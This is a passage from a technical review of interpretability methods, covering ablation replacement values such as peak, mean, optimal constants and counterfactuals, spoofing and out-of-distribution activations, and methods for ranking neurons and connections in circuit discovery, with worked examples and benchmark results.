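Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. It assumes that this is the neuron's default level, and that the neuron departs from it when the input contains something it responds to. If the distribution of activations is lopsided or has two humps, the mean can be a value the neuron rarely takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models, in steps of 10%, and measured how well the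 models still performed. With half the neurons ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Replacing activations with ones from random text lowered it to between 18% and 27%.

The advantage of the peak was small and didn't hold everywhere. In an image model, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of neurons ablated, accuracy was 11.2% with zero and 6.4% with the peak. Pochinkov and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a number inside an attention head, and avoided MLP neurons because the nonlinearity complicates the distributions of their activations. For a ReLU neuron that is off on most inputs, the peak is at or near zero, so zero ablation and peak ablation would be nearly the same.

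### A worked example

In a simple example, a network has two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs $A + B^2$. $A$ is always 3, and $B$ is 0 or 2 with equal chance, so the output is 3 or 7. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated and original outputs.

| Replacement | Value for $A$ | Mean error | Value for $B$ | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
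| Resampled | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2, at random | 8 |
| Peak | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2 (a tie) | 8 |
| Optimal constant | 3 | 0 | $\sqrt 2$ | 4 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 0 | $2 - B$ | 16 |
| Noise | $3 + \varepsilon$ | $s^2$ | $B + \varepsilon$ | $8s^2 + 3s^4$ |

Setting $B$ to its mean of 1 fixes the output at 4. The errors are then $(4-3)^2 = 1$ and $(4-7)^2 = 9$, which average 5. Resampling picks the right value half the time, for an error of 0, and the wrong value the other half, for an error of 16. The optimal constant puts the output at 5, halfway between 3 and 7, so the error is 4 on every input.

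For any constant $b$ in place of $B$, the mean error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B^2) + \big(\mathbb{E}[B^2] - b^2\big)^2 = 4 + (2 - b^2)^2$$

The 4 remains for any constant, because a fixed number can't match a quantity that varies. The second part depends on the constant and is 4 for zero, 1 for the mean and 0 for $\sqrt 2$. The mean isn't optimal here because the output depends on the square of $B$. Li and Janson show that the mean would be the best constant if the output were linear in the unit and the loss were squared error.

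### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call the first kind of damage deletion, in which the model loses information about the input that it would have used. They call the second kind spoofing, in which the replacement inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may lead the model to treat $x$ as a different input, or it may conflict with the remaining activations and produce a state that never occurred in training. The error of 9 from setting $A$ to zero comes entirely from spoofing, because $A$ never varies and so carries no information about the input.

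They illustrate the difference with a classifier that depends on one unit to tell two inputs apart. If the unit's information were missing, the sensible output would be 50% for each label, with a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, from the original output. If the experimenter instead inserts the other input's activation, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

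To separate the two effects, Li and Janson define a *total* ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resampled, peak and optimal values all qualify if the experimenter uses the same rule for every input. Averages taken separately for each sentence template don't quite qualify, because they depend on which template the input came from. Noise and counterfactual values are partial ablations. In the worked example, noise with $s = 0.5$ gives an error of about 2.2, below the error of 4 from the "optimal" value, because the noisy copy of $B$ still mostly separates 0 from 2.

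Among total ablations, none can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The proof is short. Let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; h_j = a),\, M(x)\big)$$

be the average loss when the replacement is the fixed value $a$, and let $a^*$ be the value that minimises it. A total ablation draws $a$ from a distribution that doesn't depend on $x$ (zero and mean ablation draw the same value every time). Knowing $a$ therefore reveals nothing about $x$, and the expected loss given $a$ is just $g(a)$. Averaging over the draws gives

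$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \ \ge\ g(a^*),$$

because an average can't be lower than the smallest possible value. A counterfactual replacement changes with $x$, so the argument doesn't cover it.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of the optimal constant is due to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input yet raises the loss less. They accept that the optimal constant may also cause some spoofing, because a unit that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

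They measured the size of the effect on the IOI task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks on its own:

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual losses | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

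By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage that zero ablation does to a typical component. Counterfactual ablation does about as much damage as the optimal constant for the median component, but eight times as much on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

Li and Janson then searched for circuits made of connections between components, optimising a separate circuit for each type of replacement value. In circuits with 1,000 of the roughly 32,000 connections, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactuals, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Optimal constants gave the lowest loss even though each component had one constant for all token positions, while the other methods used values specific to each position.

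The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also did comparatively well with optimal constants. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. With the other replacements, circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84% to 85% lower. If the manual circuit contains the important heads, this suggests that the other replacements increase its loss through spoofing. But the optimal constants may also compensate for important heads that the manual circuit leaves out, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

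### The price of fitting the constants

Fitting the constants avoids an arbitrary choice of value but adds many free parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Their constants act only through one vector $b$ per layer, but this still leaves up to 4,096 adjustable numbers in each of 32 layers, or 131,072 in all. With that many parameters and only a few hundred prompts, the constants could fit quirks of the training prompts, so the score has to be computed on prompts not used for fitting.

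The constants also need refitting whenever the circuit changes. Suppose two neurons $P$ and $Q$ are always equal, both 0 or both 2 with equal chance, and the output is $P \times Q$. If we ablate only $P$, the best constant is 2, which leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for $Q$. But if we ablate both and use those constants, the output is always 4 and the mean squared error is 8. Refitting the constants together so that their product is 2 reduces the error to 4.

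Li and Janson point out that this makes optimal constants impractical for methods that test one removal after another, so they fit the constants and the circuit at the same time. For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues instead trained one constant per component in advance, for up to 1,000 steps, and used the same constants throughout the search. This takes much less computation, but the constants are no longer proven optimal once other components are also ablated.

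Choosing the least damaging constants makes a necessity test harder to pass and a sufficiency test easier to pass. If the behaviour fails in a necessity test even with these constants, a bad replacement is unlikely to be the cause. In a sufficiency test, failure with these constants is strong evidence against the circuit, but success is weaker evidence for it.

In an extreme case, the constants could do the task by themselves. If every prompt in the agreement task had a plural subject, a fitted $b$ could push the output towards "are", and a circuit with no neurons would appear to work. Balancing singular and plural prompts prevents this shortcut, since a constant can't favour "are" on some inputs and "is" on others. Fitting the constants again for the fully ablated baseline exposes any other shortcuts of this kind.

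Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They refitted the constants for each circuit, which took roughly 10,000 training steps on IOI, and kept the version that did best on validation prompts. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. With optimal constants, the manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.906 and matched almost all of the model's correct choices, but only 10.0% of its errors. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the right answer on 90% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong.

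Fitting isn't the main cause of that failure, because mean ablation reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Resampling values from sentences with three different names reproduced 40.6%, but faithfulness was only 0.644. A circuit that makes more mistakes will also match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

A second task, in which a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python docstring, gives better evidence that fitted constants can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. For one automatically found circuit, replacing means with optimal constants raised faithfulness from 0.651 to 1.043 and agreement on correct answers from 66% to about 90%, but lowered agreement on errors from 69% to 60%. Although the constants were trained to match the model's whole output distribution, they made this circuit better at the task and worse at reproducing the model's mistakes.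 For the manually found circuit on the same task, both kinds of agreement improved.

Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk, that optimal constants may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for a task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. IOI fits that argument poorly, because GPT-2 small has spare heads for copying the name.

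### Counterfactual and resampled activations

A counterfactual replacement is the neuron's activation from a real run of the model on a similar prompt, and it requires no fitting. Because the two prompts share most of their tokens, the replacement is usually consistent with the activations around it. It also isolates a specific contrast. For example, replacing a neuron's activation on "The parents" with its activation on "The parent" changes only what depends on grammatical number.

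The effect of the replacement depends on whether the counterfactual is neutral or opposite. "The parent" is opposite, since it supports "is" as strongly as "The parents" supports "are". Replacing every relevant activation would turn a logit difference of 4.0 into about −4.0, while deleting the information would bring it to about 0. This is also why the counterfactual error for $B$ in the worked example is 16, twice the error from resampling. For IOI, sentences with three unrelated names are neutral. For prompts about the years of a war, Li and Janson changed the first year to one ending in 01, so that almost any continuation is valid.

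An opposite counterfactual, which is a neuron's activation on a version of the problem with a different answer, suits a study that only needs to know which neurons matter. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this replacement on the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so this difference doesn't depend on the replacement value.

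Many behaviours have no suitable counterfactual. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" after "is". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so each later token would receive an activation that belongs to a different word. The same problem arises when prompts reverse the order of two directions or when a misspelling splits a word into different tokens. Random resampling constantly has this problem. It did little damage on the year prompts, which all follow one template, and far more on IOI, whose templates differ in structure.

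Counterfactuals can also leak information about the input. In the worked example, $2 - B$ never equals $B$, but anyone who knows the rule can recover $B$ from it exactly. In a language task, the replacement usually preserves the sentence structure and the positions of the names, which may help the ablated model. Even so, Li and Janson's circuits had a higher loss with counterfactuals than with constants, which preserve nothing about the particular input. They infer that counterfactual ablation must also involve some spoofing.

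### Activations outside their normal range

A replacement value can be normal for its own neuron and still form an abnormal combination with the values of other neurons. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always fall within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. One input puts them at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt 2$ from the origin and so outside the circle. With enough such swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where each neuron can take any of its values regardless of the other.

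Pushing activations outside their normal range doesn't always matter. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, for instance because their weights multiply it by zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output.

Their example has four inputs, three ReLU units and a score equal to the sum of the units. A positive score means class A.

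| | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention adds the difference between the average class A input and the average class B input, which flips the answer to class A. The flip comes entirely from unit 3, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$ and is zero on all four natural inputs, so the flip does not confirm, as it seems to, that the experimenter has found what makes an input class A.

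Li and Janson doubt that "outside the normal distribution" is the right test for a replacement value. The other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly every ablation produces a combination that never occurs in normal operation. This does no harm if the new value is equivalent to the old one for everything downstream, but even a normal activation taken from another input can distort later computation. On this view, a replacement value should be judged by its effect on later computation, which also separates Grant and colleagues' harmless cases from their pernicious ones.

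*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested whether distance from normal activations distinguishes those cases. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which interventions relied on them. The experiments covered 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, in tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

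They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen misleading success, one that works through a planted pathway, above a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. On subject-verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62.

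These results cast doubt on two recent safeguards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the component's average:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the natural activations. It flags any $D$ above 2 and classes the divergence as pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect on the score. For a single neuron, a threshold of 2 means two standard deviations. For a vector of $d$ numbers, however, $D^2$ averages $d$ on natural data, so a perfectly ordinary 64-number activation has a $D$ of about 8. A fixed threshold of 2 would flag almost all of them, and the second rule would then count any large effect as suspect, including a genuine one.

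*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its interventions with natural variation over 3,000 trials. Interventions at one token position changed the confidence that Gemma 3 expressed. As a control, the paper also tested interventions at the next position, which moved activations about as far but had a markedly different effect. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the similar distances don't rule out a hidden pathway at the first position.

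Liu and Chen had more success testing downstream effects. They reran each intervention while confining every later MLP neuron to the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement that also checks combinations helped in some models but not others.

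Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure reached about 30% on subject-verb agreement for one method, which trains a direction to change the answer but bars it from the directions most likely to carry the answer naturally. In the models with planted pathways, most successes with trained directions on the pronoun task relied on those pathways. Optimal constants are also trained, so they may pose a similar risk, though a constant has much less freedom because it can't vary with the input. Liu and Chen altered one residual stream vector at a time, so their low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may not apply to ablations that override hundreds of thousands of neurons at once.

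## How neurons are ranked before removal

Researchers can't find the best circuit of a given size by trying every set of neurons. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible circuits, and for the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, that number has about 138,000 digits. Researchers therefore score each neuron, sort the neurons by score, and test only circuits made of the top $k$. This leaves at most $n$ candidate circuits, each contained in the next, so one misleading score can make many of them worse.

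### Ablating each neuron in turn

The most direct score is the measured effect of ablating one neuron. If $m$ is the logit difference on a prompt $x$, neuron $j$ gets

$$E_j = m\big(M(x)\big) - m\big(M(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_j = \tilde h_j))\big),$$

averaged over prompts. A positive score means that the neuron supports the correct answer, and a negative score means that it suppresses it. When $\tilde h_j$ comes from a counterfactual input, the usual name is activation patching.

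Ablating each neuron separately takes one forward pass per neuron per prompt. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) needed 97 minutes to score the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on their slowest task. The model has 448 times as many neurons as heads, so scoring its neurons at the same speed would take about 30 days, or longer if each token position were scored separately.

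A neuron's score is exact only when that neuron is removed alone, but a sufficiency test removes hundreds of thousands of neurons together. Their individual effects don't necessarily add up to the combined effect. For example, a unit with a backup, such as a name-copying head in GPT-2 small, can score close to zero because the backup compensates when only that unit is removed.

### Attribution patching

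Attribution patching estimates all the single-neuron effects at once from a gradient:

$$A_j = (h_j - \tilde h_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as $h_j$ moves away from its original value. Multiplying it by the change in $h_j$ gives a straight-line estimate of $E_j$. One backward pass is enough for every neuron because neuron $j$ acts only by adding $h_j v_j$ to the residual stream. The backward pass gives the gradient $g$ at the stream, and $\partial m / \partial h_j$ is the dot product $v_j \cdot g$.

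Each pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. For the 300 prompt pairs in one of the agreement tasks, that makes 900 passes, compared with about 138 million for exact ablation.

The estimate fails where the true relationship isn't a straight line. Suppose that a neuron $h$ supports the correct answer by switching off a later neuron that suppresses it. The later neuron's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 2h)$, and the logit difference is

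$$m = 4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 2h).$$

On the original prompt $h = 6$, so the later neuron is off and $m = 4$. On the counterfactual $h = 0$, the later neuron has an activation of 4, and $m = 0$. Ablating $h$ therefore removes the whole logit difference. But at $h = 6$ the input to the later neuron's ReLU is −8, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives $h$ a score of zero. The gradient at the counterfactual is 2, which would give a score of 12, three times the true effect.

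Such errors also occur in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the method underestimates the effect of one attention head in the IOI circuit by a factor of 4.4.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average over $Z$ points between the replacement value and the original:

$$I_j = (h_j - \tilde h_j)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}\right|_{\tilde h_j + \frac{i}{Z}(h_j - \tilde h_j)}$$

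In the example, the gradient is 2 while $h$ is below 2 and zero above that. A path from 0 to 6 crosses both regions:

| Method | Average gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching ($Z = 1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients, infinitely many steps | 0.667 | 4 |
| Exact ablation | – | 4 |

The last two scores agree because adding up the slope of a function along a path gives its total change. The agreement is exact when only $h$ moves, but researchers often save time by moving many activations together. One version interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, which takes $Z$ passes. Another interpolates the activations of one layer at a time, which takes $Z$ passes per layer according to Mueller and colleagues. Both versions divide a joint change among the neurons, so a neuron's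 score no longer equals its own ablation effect.

Integrated gradients can rank components poorly when it uses too few steps. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, ranked the components of four models on the MIB benchmark's tasks and measured CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve as circuits grow. Higher is better, and a random order gets roughly 0.25. The average CPR was 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. On IOI in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, five steps did no better than a random order. Expected gradients, a variant that needs less computation, takes the gradient at one random point on the path for each prompt pair and averages over prompts. It scored 1.31, about the same as thirty steps.

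### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that divide a network's output among its inputs. The score is

$$R_j = (h_j - \tilde h_j)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial h_j},$$

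where $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the same logit difference with some quantities held constant at their values on the current prompt:

| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | Hold the attention weights $A$ constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | Hold $\sigma(z)$ constant |
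| Gating | Product of two projections | Halve the gradient |

The model's output on the prompt doesn't change, and researchers still test the resulting circuit in the original network.

Freezing the denominator in normalisation stops the scores of contributions to a residual stream vector from cancelling out. Doubling the vector barely changes its normalised version, so the ordinary gradient along the vector is close to zero. If we score each contribution by multiplying it by this gradient, the scores add up to almost zero, however important the vector is. Holding the denominator constant makes them add up to the output.

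The half rule corrects the opposite error. With $\sigma(z)$ held constant, a neuron in a gated MLP computes $h = s\,a\,b$, where $s$ is a constant and $a$ and $b$ are both linear in the input $x$. Doubling $x$ multiplies $h$ by four, and for any function with this property

$$x \cdot \nabla h = 2h.$$

In a gated block, the product of input and gradient assigns twice as much credit as the output warrants, so a path through five such blocks would receive 32 times its proper credit. Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP for neurons at the same time, prove that halving the gradient at each gate's multiplication makes the total credit equal the output.

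Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and RelP with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

RelP also misses some effects. It would still give the neuron in the example above a score of zero, because the later ReLU is off at $h = 6$ and RelP keeps it off. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, its scores also leave out a neuron's effect on which tokens a later head attends to. In the tests by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, RelP averaged a CPR of only 0.72 for components, compared with 1.32 for AttnLRP, a related method that passes credit through the attention weights. Restoring the ordinary gradient through those weights raised RelP's CPR to only 0.85,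 so freezing them explains at most part of the gap. RelP also needs suitable rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work on any differentiable network.

### Learned masks

The gradient methods score each unit while the others are intact or move along a fixed path. A learned mask instead adjusts all the scores together while many units are ablated. Each neuron gets a mask value $z_j$ between 0 and 1, and the network runs with

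$$h_j \leftarrow z_j h_j + (1 - z_j)\,\tilde h_j.$$

Gradient descent optimizes a mask to keep the output close to the original, while a penalty on the sum of its entries $z_j$ pushes most of them towards zero.

Intermediate values are a problem, since a network may work well with thousands of half-ablated neurons and fail once the experimenter rounds each $z_j$ to 0 or 1. The hard-concrete distribution is a common remedy. It adds noise, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clips it:

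$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta_j\right), \qquad z_j = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta_j$ is the learned score and $\beta$ sets how gradual the transition is. The mask is exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 11/12. Training therefore includes many complete ablations, but the values in between still supply a gradient for $\theta_j$.

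Li and Janson introduced uniform gradient sampling alongside optimal ablation. The method sets some mask values to 0 or 1 and draws others uniformly from the range between. As with integrated gradients, the draw is uniform because, with everything else fixed, the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the full effect of ablating the unit.

Training a mask takes thousands of steps, and the result depends on the learning rate and the penalty weight. Most versions also produce a mask for only one circuit size, so comparing several sizes means training several masks. Uniform gradient sampling uses so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on their two smallest models.

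### Searching over sets

A search tests actual sets of units and uses each result to decide what to test next. The best-known method, automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), is greedy. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes ACDC as starting from the full network and removing a connection whenever the task score stays within a set tolerance of the full model's. The remaining connections form the circuit.

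Greedy search can also build a circuit up from nothing, adding whichever neuron helps most at each step. Choosing 200 of Llama's neurons this way would take about 92 million runs per prompt. Beam search keeps the best $b$ partial circuits at each step instead of only one, so it may recover from a bad early choice, but it takes roughly $b$ times as much compute. These searches are practical for components, or for a shortlist of neurons already selected by a faster method.

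ACDC's extra computation can produce much smaller circuits. In four of their models, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC's final circuits with circuits of the same size found by integrated gradients. The ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the integrated gradients circuits kept 2% to 15%. The integrated gradients circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to match ACDC's accuracy.

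The result of a greedy search depends on the order in which it tries the units. If two units can replace each other, ACDC will probably remove whichever one it tries first and then have to keep the other.

### Signed and absolute scores

After scoring the neurons, the experimenter has to decide how to treat negative scores. A signed ranking orders neurons from most positive to most negative, so it keeps the neurons that help and removes suppressors, which have negative scores, first. An absolute ranking ignores the sign and keeps neurons with large effects.

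Take three neurons whose effects are +6, −3 and +1 and simply add up, so the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit 0:

| Neurons kept | Signed ranking | Faithfulness | Absolute ranking | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 1.50 | +6 | 1.50 |
| 2 | +6, +1 | 1.75 | +6, −3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +6, +1, −3 | 1.00 | +6, −3, +1 | 1.00 |

With two neurons, the signed circuit performs the task better than the full model does, while the absolute circuit is closer to the full model. Mueller and colleagues treat these as separate goals, each with its own metric. CPR increases with the circuit's performance, even beyond the full model's. CMD is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so it increases with deviation in either direction, and lower is better. *When Attribution Patching Lies* therefore selects connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

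For attention heads, signed rankings did better than unsigned ones even on a measure that doesn't reward faithfulness above 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged faithfulness over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, in 15 combinations of model and task. Signed rankings scored 0.59 and unsigned rankings 0.50 with exact ablation, 0.53 and 0.43 with attribution patching, and 0.48 and 0.44 with integrated gradients. An explanation of how a model reaches its answer may still need to include the suppressors, which a signed ranking puts last.

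### Ranking within layers or across the network

A network-wide ranking compares neurons in different layers directly, so the number taken from each layer depends on the scores. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, seven of the ten highest-scoring neurons that Arora and colleagues list at "cars" are in the last three of Llama's 32 layers. If every layer had an equal quota, some of the circuit's places would go to neurons in layers that do little at that position.

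The comparison is fair only if scores mean the same thing in every layer. Without the half rule, early neurons would tend to get inflated scores because their effects pass through more gated blocks. Ranking within each layer avoids this problem because multiplying every score in a layer by the same amount doesn't change their order. Naganna and colleagues chose their arithmetic neurons this way, taking the same number from each late layer. The drawback is that the experimenter sets how the circuit is spread over the layers instead of finding it from the data.

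### How the rankings compare

MIB compares ranking methods on the same models and tasks, though its circuits consist mostly of connections between components, not neurons. It also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for IOI. For that model, the score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit outranks one outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The other columns give CMD. The last two rows are entries to the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

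| Ranking method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
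| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Combination of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrapped selection | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Exact patching ranked first or tied for first in GPT-2, but it did far worse than its approximations in Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

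Tests on whole components gave a similar result. In the comparison by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, ranking by exact ablation effects averaged a CPR of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for integrated gradients with ten steps. When they instead restored one component at a time in a run on the counterfactual input, the resulting ranking was about as good as a random order. This may be because restoring one component achieves little when a behaviour needs several in sequence. On attention heads, however, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that signed exact ablation beat every gradient method they tried, on both faithfulness and the damage done by removing the circuit.

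In the shared task, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from attribution patching, both kinds of integrated gradients and a learned mask that started from gradient scores. On IOI in GPT-2, this average reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs.

Another team worked on how to select connections after scoring them. Some connections have positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others, so the sign of the average may depend on which prompts are sampled. The team used bootstrapping, drawing repeated random samples from the training prompts, and discarded connections whose sign wasn't consistent. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive connections and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. Finally, it used integer linear programming to choose the whole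 set at once instead of adding connections greedily. This last step would change nothing when selecting individual neurons instead of connections, since the $k$ highest scores already have the largest possible sum. The method matched or beat the standard ones on most tasks but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

RelP's results depend heavily on the test. For connections in Llama, Arora and colleagues found that RelP had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as attribution patching and slightly better than the 0.10 for integrated gradients over inputs. This is hard to reconcile with RelP's weak CPR for components. Neither result is about neurons, for which the best evidence still comes from the agreement task.

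### Newer methods

The current leader on MIB's public ranking is Matryoshka attribution, which learns one ordering for all circuit sizes. At each training step it draws a random number $k$ of units to keep and sets the masks to

$$z_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k),$$

where $s_j$ is the unit's score and the method chooses $c_k$ so that the masks add up to $k$. It then adjusts the scores to improve the output. Raising $k$ raises every mask value, so a unit never drops out as the circuit grows. For components this took 500 backward passes. In its simplest form, the first training step amounts on average to integrated gradients, with more weight on the middle of the path. Later steps depart from that, because the scores decide which units are mostly ablated when the method computes the next gradient.

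For connections, the method averaged a CPR of 5.6, while the next entry had 1.95. But this means that, averaged over circuit sizes, faithfulness was more than five times that of the full model. The method trains its scores to maximise the logit difference, which favours removing anything that suppresses the answer.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the published component rankings from Matryoshka attribution with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which ablates whole sets of units, learns which sets do the most damage, and gradually shrinks them. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. On CMD, where lower is better and outperforming the full model worsens the score, it averaged about 0.92 and JuntaLearner about 0.24. The compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. On the task where exact ablation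 took 97 minutes to score Llama's heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, but it was slower than exact ablation on smaller models.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* stays closer to the original gradient method and adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes. On MIB, this gave a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both attribution patching and integrated gradients in five of six settings. *IBCircuit* (2026), which selects components using an objective from information theory, recovered the known IOI circuit better than its competitors but did worse than ACDC on the task of continuing a range of years. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) performed about as well as the gradient methods.

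Arora, Acharya and colleagues also tested their method on individual MLP neurons in Llama. With the default settings of Adam, the standard optimiser for such training, the method was worse than integrated gradients at finding small neuron circuits that still gave the right answer. Adam rescales each score's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which hides the difference between neurons with large and tiny effects. Raising a constant that limits this rescaling, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, closed the gap with integrated gradients.

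## How many neurons to keep and how to space the levels

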